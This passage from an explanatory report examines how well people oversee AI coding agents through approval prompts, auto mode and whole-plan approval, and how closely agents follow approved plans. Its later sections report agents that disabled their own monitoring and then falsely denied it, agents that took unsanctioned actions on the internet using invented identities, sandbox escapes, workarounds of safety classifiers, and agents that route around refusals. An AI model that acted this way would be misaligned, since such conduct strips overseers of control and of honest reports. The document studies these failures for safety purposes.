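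Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real work, but comparing flagged sessions can mislead. Suppose people run 1,000 sessions in each mode, 6 in each cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of those. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones in total, serious harm occurs in 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones, even though the modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

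Users also chose their own mode, and in March the company had warned against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If people followed that advice, manual sessions would have included more of the work where a mistake could cause serious damage. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under a standing permission, without anyone seeing a prompt. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence that manual approval caused the extra harm.

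### Reports of damaged files

Public accounts of accidents give more detail about individual cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The study excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

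User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let actions run automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for them to judge the request; a few involved both problems. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts more than the users, since the alternative to automatic approval was often answering hundreds of prompts in one session.

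One user of Cursor, a coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described at least some permanent damage.

These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to an accident, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness that somebody found without demonstrating any harm. Faults in the harness were a factor in 218 reports and faults in the model in 168, so user review was the least common of the three factors. Because people approve many dangerous actions when prompted, it's also unclear how many of the 80 cases a prompt would have prevented.

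### Why dangerous requests get through

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the file name.

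Most also said they adjusted their attention to the risk: 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of blatantly dangerous commands, and they should have caught more if they had done the same. The testers may have cared less because the code was not theirs, or people may overestimate their own vigilance. The survey can't settle this because it recorded what volunteers said about themselves.

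The interviews and experiments point to four causes, which need different remedies.

An agent can ask for approval faster than a person can consider each request. One interviewee found reading every request exhausting, and another said that it defeated the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each of their 18 requests. At that pace, answering the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take more than an hour and a half. People who can't keep up have to skim, grant a standing permission or stop using the agent.

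Even someone who receives only a few requests a week can stop reading them if they all turn out to be safe. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that permissions had been a concern at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things and so "I stopped caring". A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. An unread approval usually has the same result as a careful one, so people don't learn from experience that they have stopped checking. Removing safe requests could help, because people would see fewer prompts and a larger share of them would deserve refusal.

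**Some prompts show a command but not its effect.** A person who reads every word may still be unable to tell what will happen. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In another example, Codex asked to run a long line of code whose only effect was to replace one word in a file outside the project. The user could also choose to stop being asked about that kind of edit, including edits to other files.

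According to Wang and colleagues, usually only file edits come with previews of changes, so requests to run commands generally have this weakness. The classifier can have the same problem. Willison described a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the package's tests. The download command looks ordinary, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could recognise it as malicious.

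**Time pressure.** A deadline can make people approve a request without reading it, even if it is clear and they have seen few others. One practitioner with three hours left to deliver some work described reading nothing, testing whether the result worked and then releasing it. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver. Such tests can show that the new code runs, but not that the agent changed nothing else. Clearer wording won't help much if the person has already decided not to read the request.

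Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. After one interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex was still complying with the refusals. An agent that finds a safe alternative is doing what its designers intended, but a prompt to approve a single command gives the user no way to forbid the whole approach.

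### When approving without reading is reasonable

Reading has a cost, so it isn't always worth doing. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *c* the probability that reading it would lead the person to stop the harm, *L* the loss from the harm and *t* the time spent reading, with *L* and *t* both measured in time. Reading saves more than it costs if:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, reading a request takes 10 seconds, and a reader catches 60% of the harmful ones. Reading is then worthwhile only if the harm is worse than losing about four and a half hours of work. If the reader catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about twenty hours. People therefore have a good reason not to read prompts that don't help them recognize harmful requests.

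On this reasoning, an engineer can sensibly approve file changes without reading each request if a saved version can restore the files in a minute, or if the agent works in a sandbox that holds no valuable data or credentials and has no connection to outside systems. Many practitioners already make this distinction. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. However, read-only access is not always harmless, since an agent that reads a password may later send it somewhere.

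Some experienced users seem to supervise the agent instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

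Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That can work when a mistake is visible and reversible. It would not save the backup, because the engineer would interrupt the agent only after the snapshot was gone.

The calculation also assumes that the person who saves time by not reading bears the loss. An employee who approves the deletion without reading the request may save ten seconds, while the company loses its customer database. A company therefore has reason to require more care than its employees would choose, particularly with production systems and other people's data.

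By December 2026, most interactive Claude Code users no longer had to choose a way to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or employer has set another default. When Anthropic announced the change in August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment suggests that an ordinary prompt is a poor way to do this. An engineer reviewing the snapshot deletion would need to see it separately from the routine requests, with the list of other backups and enough time to check that list before answering.

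## Whether people scrutinise whole plans before approving them

Claude Code's users reject 39% of whole plans but 3% of single actions, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. If users rejected those plans because they had found something dangerous in them, approving whole plans would be a much better safeguard than approving each action.

### What a rejection shows

Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans. The engineer might reject the storage plan after discovering what the snapshot in step six contains. Reading the plan might also make the engineer reconsider the work itself, for example because an audit is coming and nobody should touch the archive of past invoices. Or the engineer might want temporary files to last sixty days instead of thirty. All three would count as rejections in the statistic.

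Users can't have been detecting harm in most of the plans they rejected unless harmful plans are very common. If one plan in ten was harmful and users rejected every harmful one, then of the 39 plans they rejected out of every 100, 10 were harmful and 29 were harmless. If one plan in a hundred was harmful, at least 38 of the 39 were harmless.

Plan length alone could also explain the contrast. If users objected to 3% of steps and rejected any plan containing such a step, they would reject 39% of sixteen-step plans without paying any more attention to each step. Users may also ask for a plan mainly when they expect to discuss the work.

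Rejecting the plan for some other reason gives little protection, because the agent usually resubmits it. If the engineer objects to the thirty-day limit in step seven, the agent changes it to sixty and submits the plan again with step six unchanged. The engineer gets another chance to notice the snapshot, but is now likely to be checking whether the agent made the requested change.

### Trust in flawed and sound plans

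He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people judge plans whose quality is known. They had 248 people complete six everyday tasks with a simulated assistant. The assistant wrote a plan of numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a currency purchase. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

- One group could change neither the plan nor the actions.
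- One could edit the plan before execution.
- One could approve, correct or replace each action during execution.
- One could do both.

Participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result. They said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, and counted a participant's trust as matching the plan's quality if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

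Three of the assistant's original plans were flawed and three were sound. Trust matched quality in only 3% to 27% of cases on tasks with flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, and in 75% to 97% on tasks with sound ones. Anyone who trusted nearly every plan would have produced the same pattern, so the higher figures don't show that people could recognise a sound plan.

The two groups that couldn't edit plans show that this happened, because all of their roughly 127 members judged the same six plans. The table gives the share of members who trusted each plan, calculated from the published figures. The last column shows how often the assistant got the right result in the group that could change nothing.

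| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Both transactions in one step | 84% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | A last step that no available tool could carry out | 94% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | None | 95% | 95% |
| Book return flights | None | 86% | 98% |
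| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

However, the flaws differed from the one in the storage plan. In the currency task, the assistant could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but participants had to remember it and apply it to a plan that mentioned both transactions. None of the flaws was a harmful step, and someone who misses a formatting error might still object to deleting a database.

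The scoring also understates how well people judged one task and overstates it for another, because the researchers asked about the outcome but scored the answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so many of the people who trusted it were marked wrong even though they were right about the outcome. The plan for Japan got the top rating, so people who trusted it were marked correct. But it nearly always led to a wrong result, usually because the assistant chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

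The experiment can't fully separate the effect of a plan's quality from that of the task's stakes, because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. The higher stakes probably don't explain why participants trusted the flawed plans, since people who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less. The assistant also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model by 2026, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents, and the experiment is mainly useful as evidence about people. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by being clearly organised and covering most of the request, and newer models write plans that are at least as plausible.

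### When people edit plans

Of the 121 people in the experiment who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times.

Average plan quality nevertheless fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other. Editing helped with the currency plan, where some people noticed that they had to split the step containing both transactions. The share of correct results rose from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other, so most people still missed the problem. Editing made the sound plans worse on average. Their scores could only fall because they already had the highest possible rating, but one set of results was also worse. When nobody could correct individual actions, the assistant set the alarms correctly for 95% of people who left the plan alone and 75% of those who could edit it.

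Human involvement during execution helped most with the trip to Japan. With no human involvement, 6% of the results were correct, compared with 23% when people could correct each action. The assistant chose the wrong itinerary after the plan was finished, so no one reviewing the plan could have caught the mistake.

Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who could edit plans were less confident in them and judged them no more accurately. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

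A reviewer who can edit a plan avoids the take-it-or-leave-it choice that Romer and Rosenthal described, but editing helps only if the reviewer knows what each change will do. The engineer could quickly delete step six, but could just as easily delete a step that served as a safeguard.

### Trust in revised plans

A user who rejects a plan will often ask for a revision, and may then trust the new version more than they should. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in a preliminary study with 30 people. A robot with two grippers had to move balls between rooms, and participants judged whether each plan would put every ball in the right room. Some plans came from a conventional search program that was always right. The rest came from the language model GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong.

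Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. With the basic version of the language-model planner, they judged an average of 1.52 of the two plans correctly. In another version, participants chose one of two steps as a starting point, and the model rewrote the plan from there before they gave their verdict. Average trust was higher after the revision than with the basic version (4.45 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale), but participants judged fewer plans correctly, an average of 1.38.

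Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that a revision can raise trust without improving judgement. The researchers suggest that people may assume a planner corrects itself when it gets the chance. The same model wrote both versions, with no guarantee that the second would be better.

In another version, participants also received explanations and judged 1.76 plans correctly on average, a significant improvement. But each explanation told them whether the plan was right, and why, before they decided, and they still misjudged about 12% of the plans. This result is not evidence that a planner's own explanation would help, since it could repeat the planner's mistake.

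Even without explanations, participants judged 76% of the language model's plans correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The screen showed everything they needed, including where each ball started and where it had to go, and they could follow the robot's moves one at a time. The engineer would need a list of the other backups to check step six in a similar way.

### How developers plan with agents

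Interviews with developers suggest that many rejections are an ordinary part of writing a plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, conducted in July and August 2025. Twelve of the interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers often drafted plans with the agent over several rounds. They asked why it wanted two classes or a particular folder structure, told it which of several approaches to take, and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. They also divided large jobs into small tasks to test separately. They worked this way mainly because changing a design takes less work than changing finished code. Much of this scrutiny concerns whether the agent will build what the developer wants, so a developer could question every design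 choice in a plan without looking for a step that destroys data.

The developers also found it hard to know how much detail a plan needed. In one developer's example, a user asks for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent programs only those three points, but a good solution would also let the user say how long to stop. The plan had seemed complete because a human programmer would have filled in the missing detail.

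Several developers then reviewed the finished work by checking the plan instead of reading all the code, assuming that the agent had done what the plan described. One said they didn't care what the agent did in between. Most developers also rarely watched the agent while it worked. Reviewing the plan can therefore replace later checks, so an engineer who overlooks step six at the start may not have another chance to notice it.

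They also tended to defer to the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer said they usually had to trust the model about the details of a software library they had never used. An engineer who is new to a storage account has the same reason to defer, and is also the least likely to know where the backups are.

We can't tell from the interviews how common any of this is. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that only a minority of people supervise agents closely, since 30.8% of respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Several of the people they interviewed skipped the reasoning that agents display because it took too much time or contained too much information.

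### Reviewing work that is already finished

Some of the developers also treated passing tests as proof that an agent's code was correct. An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable that can be. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it had a visible defect that made the checks fail. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

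The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they observably do to check it, such as reading the code or running it on their own examples.
- **Effective oversight** is whether their checking finds and fixes the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The share of plans that Claude Code users reject is also 39%, but the two figures measure different things. A rejected plan is evidence of behavioural oversight, because the user responded to it, whereas fixing a known defect is effective oversight.

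Dissanayake and colleagues give no comparable rate for visible defects, reporting only that participants readily identified them. When the checks failed, a comment pointed out the problem, and participants had to get the checks to pass before they could hand in their work.

Participants who missed a silent defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company could therefore learn little by asking its engineers whether they are confident in the plans they approve. Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a somewhat better guide. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they fixed the defect.

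Most of the failures were not due to a lack of activity. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests:

- In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task.
- In 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30 they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26 they fixed the defect. They fixed two others by less targeted checking or by reading the code.

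One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds, and the defective code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. In the storage example, asking the agent to double-check its plan is like rerunning the supplied example, while looking up the other backups of the customer database would expose the mistake.

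Participants' success at fixing a defect depended heavily on which defect it was. Nine of 12 fixed the missing refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a fault that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. A single catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of harm. For example, an engineer might reliably reject a step called "delete the customer database" but approve deleting a snapshot with an obsolete name.

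Knowledge of the subject seemed to help more than experience with agents. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than those with less.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect and they interpreted the results better. Encountering a visible defect may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and across the whole experiment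 participants did about equally well before and after a visible defect.

These figures don't measure how often reviewers catch bad steps in plans. A plan is shorter than the code that carries it out and needs less technical knowledge to read, which may make a bad step easier to spot. But the participants could test the code by running it, while a reviewer can't test a plan without carrying it out unless the system offers a simulation.

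### What a plan shows and what it leaves out

Plans and single requests give the engineer different information about the same deletion.

| What the engineer needs to know | Eight-step plan | Single deletion request |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent wants to delete the snapshot | To reduce the storage bill | Often not stated |
| What happens before and after | Listed in order | Not shown |
| Whether the agent will check for other backups first | No step mentions it | Not shown |
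| Which snapshot it will delete | "A large snapshot left over from a finished project" | The exact identifier |
| What depends on the snapshot | Not shown | Not shown |

The plan makes purpose, order and scope easier to judge. The engineer can see that the agent intends to delete things in several parts of the account, and can object that this goes beyond what the company asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, one command might delete a copy of a file because another exists, and a later command might delete the folder containing the other copy. Each command looks harmless alone, so a reviewer has to consider both to see that the file will be lost.

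The storage plan could have this problem. Step four removes duplicate copies of installation files, and step five clears old test results. If the agent keeps the copy in the test results folder, step five will delete the only one left. The plan doesn't show which copy the agent will keep, so the engineer would have to think to ask.

Plans usually leave out parameters, the specific values that an agent passes to a tool, such as a file name or an amount of money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in these values. In He and colleagues' study, the assistant had a top-rated plan in 717 cases but still got the wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of those failures, it chose the right action but gave it at least one wrong value. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action.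 A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes, but a reviewer still couldn't see them in the plan.

Side effects are hard to see in either form. For example, step one moves old log files to a cheaper class of storage, where reading them may cost more, so the bill could rise if another program reads those logs every night.

A more detailed plan would show more parameters, but it would also take longer to read. Some participants in He and colleagues' experiment already complained that the plans were too detailed. If the storage plan listed every file and snapshot, it would include the identifier needed to look up the backup, but the engineer would have to find it among hundreds of others.

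### The lack of a direct test

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing plan-level approval. It compared four oversight strategies by having 48 people supervise agents on the live web. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at stopping visible problematic actions by as much.

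This is some evidence that planning first makes an agent's work safer, but it doesn't show that people found bad steps in the plans. They may have, or the agents may have strayed less because they had a plan to follow, which could help even if nobody read it. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement, and a step like "Delete a large snapshot left over from a finished project" doesn't look as if it does.

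A brief search found no published experiment that puts harmful steps into otherwise sensible plans and measures how many reviewers reject the plans for that reason. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did this for single commands, but how often reviewers catch harmful steps in plans seems to be unknown. A company that used the 39% rejection rate as an estimate could badly overestimate or underestimate it.

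Such an experiment would have to record why people rejected a plan, and show other reviewers the same plan without the harmful step. Otherwise, objections to the thirty-day limit would count as successes. It would also need many participants if harmful plans were as rare as they are in ordinary work. If 100 reviewers each read 20 plans and one plan in a hundred was harmful, they would see only 20 harmful plans in total. If they caught half of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

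## Whether agents carry out the plan that was approved

Suppose the engineer strikes out step six of the storage plan, which deletes the backup snapshot, and approves the other seven steps. In many agents, nothing prevents the model from deleting the snapshot anyway. The harness in these agents puts the approved plan in the model's prompt, and the model chooses each tool call based on the whole prompt. By the thirtieth call, the plan is a small part of that prompt, which also contains file listings, error messages and the model's earlier reasoning. If the model requests the deletion, the harness runs it as long as the agent's credentials allow it.

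CaMeL avoids this problem because ordinary software runs its plans. In most other designs, the approval restricts the agent only to the extent that the model follows the text of the plan.

### How closely coding agents follow a set plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, measured this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair faults in software. Its standard system prompt sets out four phases:

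1. **Navigation:** find and read the relevant code.
2. **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the fault.
3. **Patch:** edit the code.
4. **Validation:** run tests to check the repair.

Four models worked under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations. Two variations left out a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added one (running the project's existing tests or writing a summary). Another moved the patch ahead of reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps. SWE-agent did not enforce any of these plans.

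The researchers sorted each agent's actions into phases and scored every run on three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- **Order** is the share of the plan's phases that first appear in the right sequence.
- **Fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does something the plan doesn't mention.

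The overall score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the result, skipping reproduction and validation. It covered two of the plan's four phases, so its coverage was 0.5. Its order score was also 0.5, because only those two phases appeared in sequence. It did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity was 1. Overall compliance was (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63, and the repair failed.

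The score measures how closely a run resembles the plan, not how safe it is. An agent that completed all eight storage steps in order and then deleted the live customer database would score 1 for coverage, 1 for order and 8/9 for fidelity, or about 0.96 overall. An agent that deleted the wrong snapshot in step six but otherwise followed the plan would score the maximum of 1.

Compliance varied widely between models. The table gives the scores when the prompt repeated the plan every five steps. The three separate measures are for runs in which the agent repaired the fault.

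| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall, successful runs | Overall, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The repetition improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance but barely changed the other three models' overall scores. Devstral-small completed nearly every phase but often added others, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases but skipped or reordered some. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1's low scores are harder to interpret because, in several of the altered settings, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended. Some of its missing phases therefore reflect that failure rather than a different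 way of working.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that the models were less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The comparison uses only 31 problems, because the researchers kept just those that at least one model could solve with the standard plan. On these problems, the agents spent much of their effort moving back and forth between reading and patching, often without reaching validation.

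### Plans and habits

A high compliance score doesn't prove that the plan controlled the agent. Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases in order, apparently because it had learned to in training. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small's order score in successful runs was 0.75, the same score an agent gets by keeping to the usual order.

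Leaving a phase out did not reliably prevent it either. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote reproduction tests even when the plan no longer included them. The prompt omitted the phase but did not forbid it. An engineer who strikes out step six does the same, so an agent that habitually clears old snapshots might delete this one anyway. The engineer could add "do not delete any snapshots", which would be clearer, but it would still be a written instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

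Repeating the plan every five steps led all four models to solve more problems, and Liu and colleagues report that it reduced departures from the plan. This supports their explanation that a plan loses influence as the prompt fills up. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within them for longer, though departures are still possible with either remedy.

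Following an incomplete plan closely could also do more damage than having no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it relied on that phase to catch wrong patches. The models did not reliably make up for what the plan lacked. Likewise, an agent given a storage plan with no check for other backups might skip that check, even if it would have made it without a plan.

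Each model also solved between 4 and 16 problems consistently only when it had no plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, which it then kept trying to pass. Without the plan, it went straight to a correct patch, though it may have remembered the answer from training. The researchers recommend treating low compliance as a warning during a run, but advise against training agents to maximise compliance.

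These were standard workflows that developers had written into a system prompt, not plans that a user had read and approved. Nobody told the models that a person had authorised only those four phases, and skipping a test put nobody's data at risk. An agent might take an explicit approval more seriously. The four models were also well behind the best ones by late 2026. The study is good evidence that putting a plan in a prompt doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it, but it doesn't show how often a current agent would take a step that its user had removed.

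### Which departures need fresh approval

An agent can depart from the storage plan in four ways, and they don't all call for the same response.

| Departure | Example | Needs fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | The agent doesn't compress the invoice archive | Only if a later step relied on it |
| Added step | It finds an idle database and deletes it | Yes, if the step changes anything |
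| Different parameters | It moves logs older than nine days, not ninety | Yes, unless the new value is within an approved range |
| Replanning after a surprise | A disk on its list is in use again | No, if it leaves the disk alone; yes, if it wants to detach and delete it |

Skipping a step usually means the agent changes less than the engineer allowed, so a note in the final report is enough. But suppose the engineer had added "confirm that another backup exists" before step six. If the agent skipped this check and went ahead with the deletion, it would be doing something the engineer had not approved, even though the deletion was in the plan.

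Steps that an agent adds to the plan are easier to judge. The agent rarely needs consent to read another folder or list more disks, unless the data is private. It does need consent to delete, send or buy something that the plan didn't mention, however sensible the action seems.

Changes to an approved step's parameters are harder to notice, because the log still shows that the agent completed the step. If the plan didn't specify which snapshot to delete, the agent could delete any that fits the wording of step six and report that it had followed the plan. Before an irreversible step, the agent should submit the identifier for approval.

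Agents should sometimes revise an approved plan. For example, an agent that finds a disk back in use should not delete it just because the plan lists it. But requiring approval for every revision would bring back the frequent requests that plan-level approval is meant to avoid. A workable rule is for the agent to ask again when the revised plan would change something the reviewer hasn't agreed to change, or would make a change harder to undo.

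In many products, the agent itself applies that rule, so it decides whether its own departure from the plan is small enough to need no approval.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which agents made that kind of decision badly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history. During a later repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program to a new system and removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

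Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring and concluded that ordinary instructions allowed them to weaken it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The people who gave those instructions presumably hadn't imagined this reading, so it would have been hard for them to rule it out in advance. The false denial also shows why an engineer can't rely on asking an agent whether it kept to the plan. The cloud provider's log of deletions would be better evidence.

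The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. The report covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

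In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

That refusal was a success for human review, but not for the kind of review that a company plans. The maintainer worked on an outside project and had no part in the test. The evaluation did not require approval for actions on the internet, so nobody at AISI had approved the step or had a chance to reject it. The maintainer was also protecting a project and judging a stranger's code, which may make a person more suspicious than a routine request from their own assistant would.

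The test conditions made such behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents also had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

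AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Asking an agent whether its next step is acceptable is therefore a weak control, since the agent may correctly say no and take the step anyway.

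### How common this is

Incident reports can't show how often agents exceed their authority. Anthropic's Siren test measures one form of this by giving a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and placing something useful outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models had. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. This suggests that many of the models would have stayed inside if someone had told them where the limits were.

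The figures are much lower in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. More rarely, the model launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

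A completion is a single model response, and one task can need hundreds. If each task took 300 completions and these cases were spread evenly at the maximum rate of 0.01%, about 3% of tasks would contain one. The true share is probably lower, because the actual rate was below 0.01% and several cases may have come from the same task. However, the figure includes only cases that the monitoring caught.

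Newer models seem to be better at staying within their authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does this better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Test results are less reliable if the model suspects it is being tested. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checked the model's internal activity as well as its words for this suspicion. In 43% of the audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

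A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would at work, which would make the sandbox figures too optimistic. But the AISI investigation suggests that a model may also take more liberties when it believes no real person will be harmed, which would make the figures too pessimistic. A company shouldn't assume that these errors cancel out.

### Tying execution to the approval

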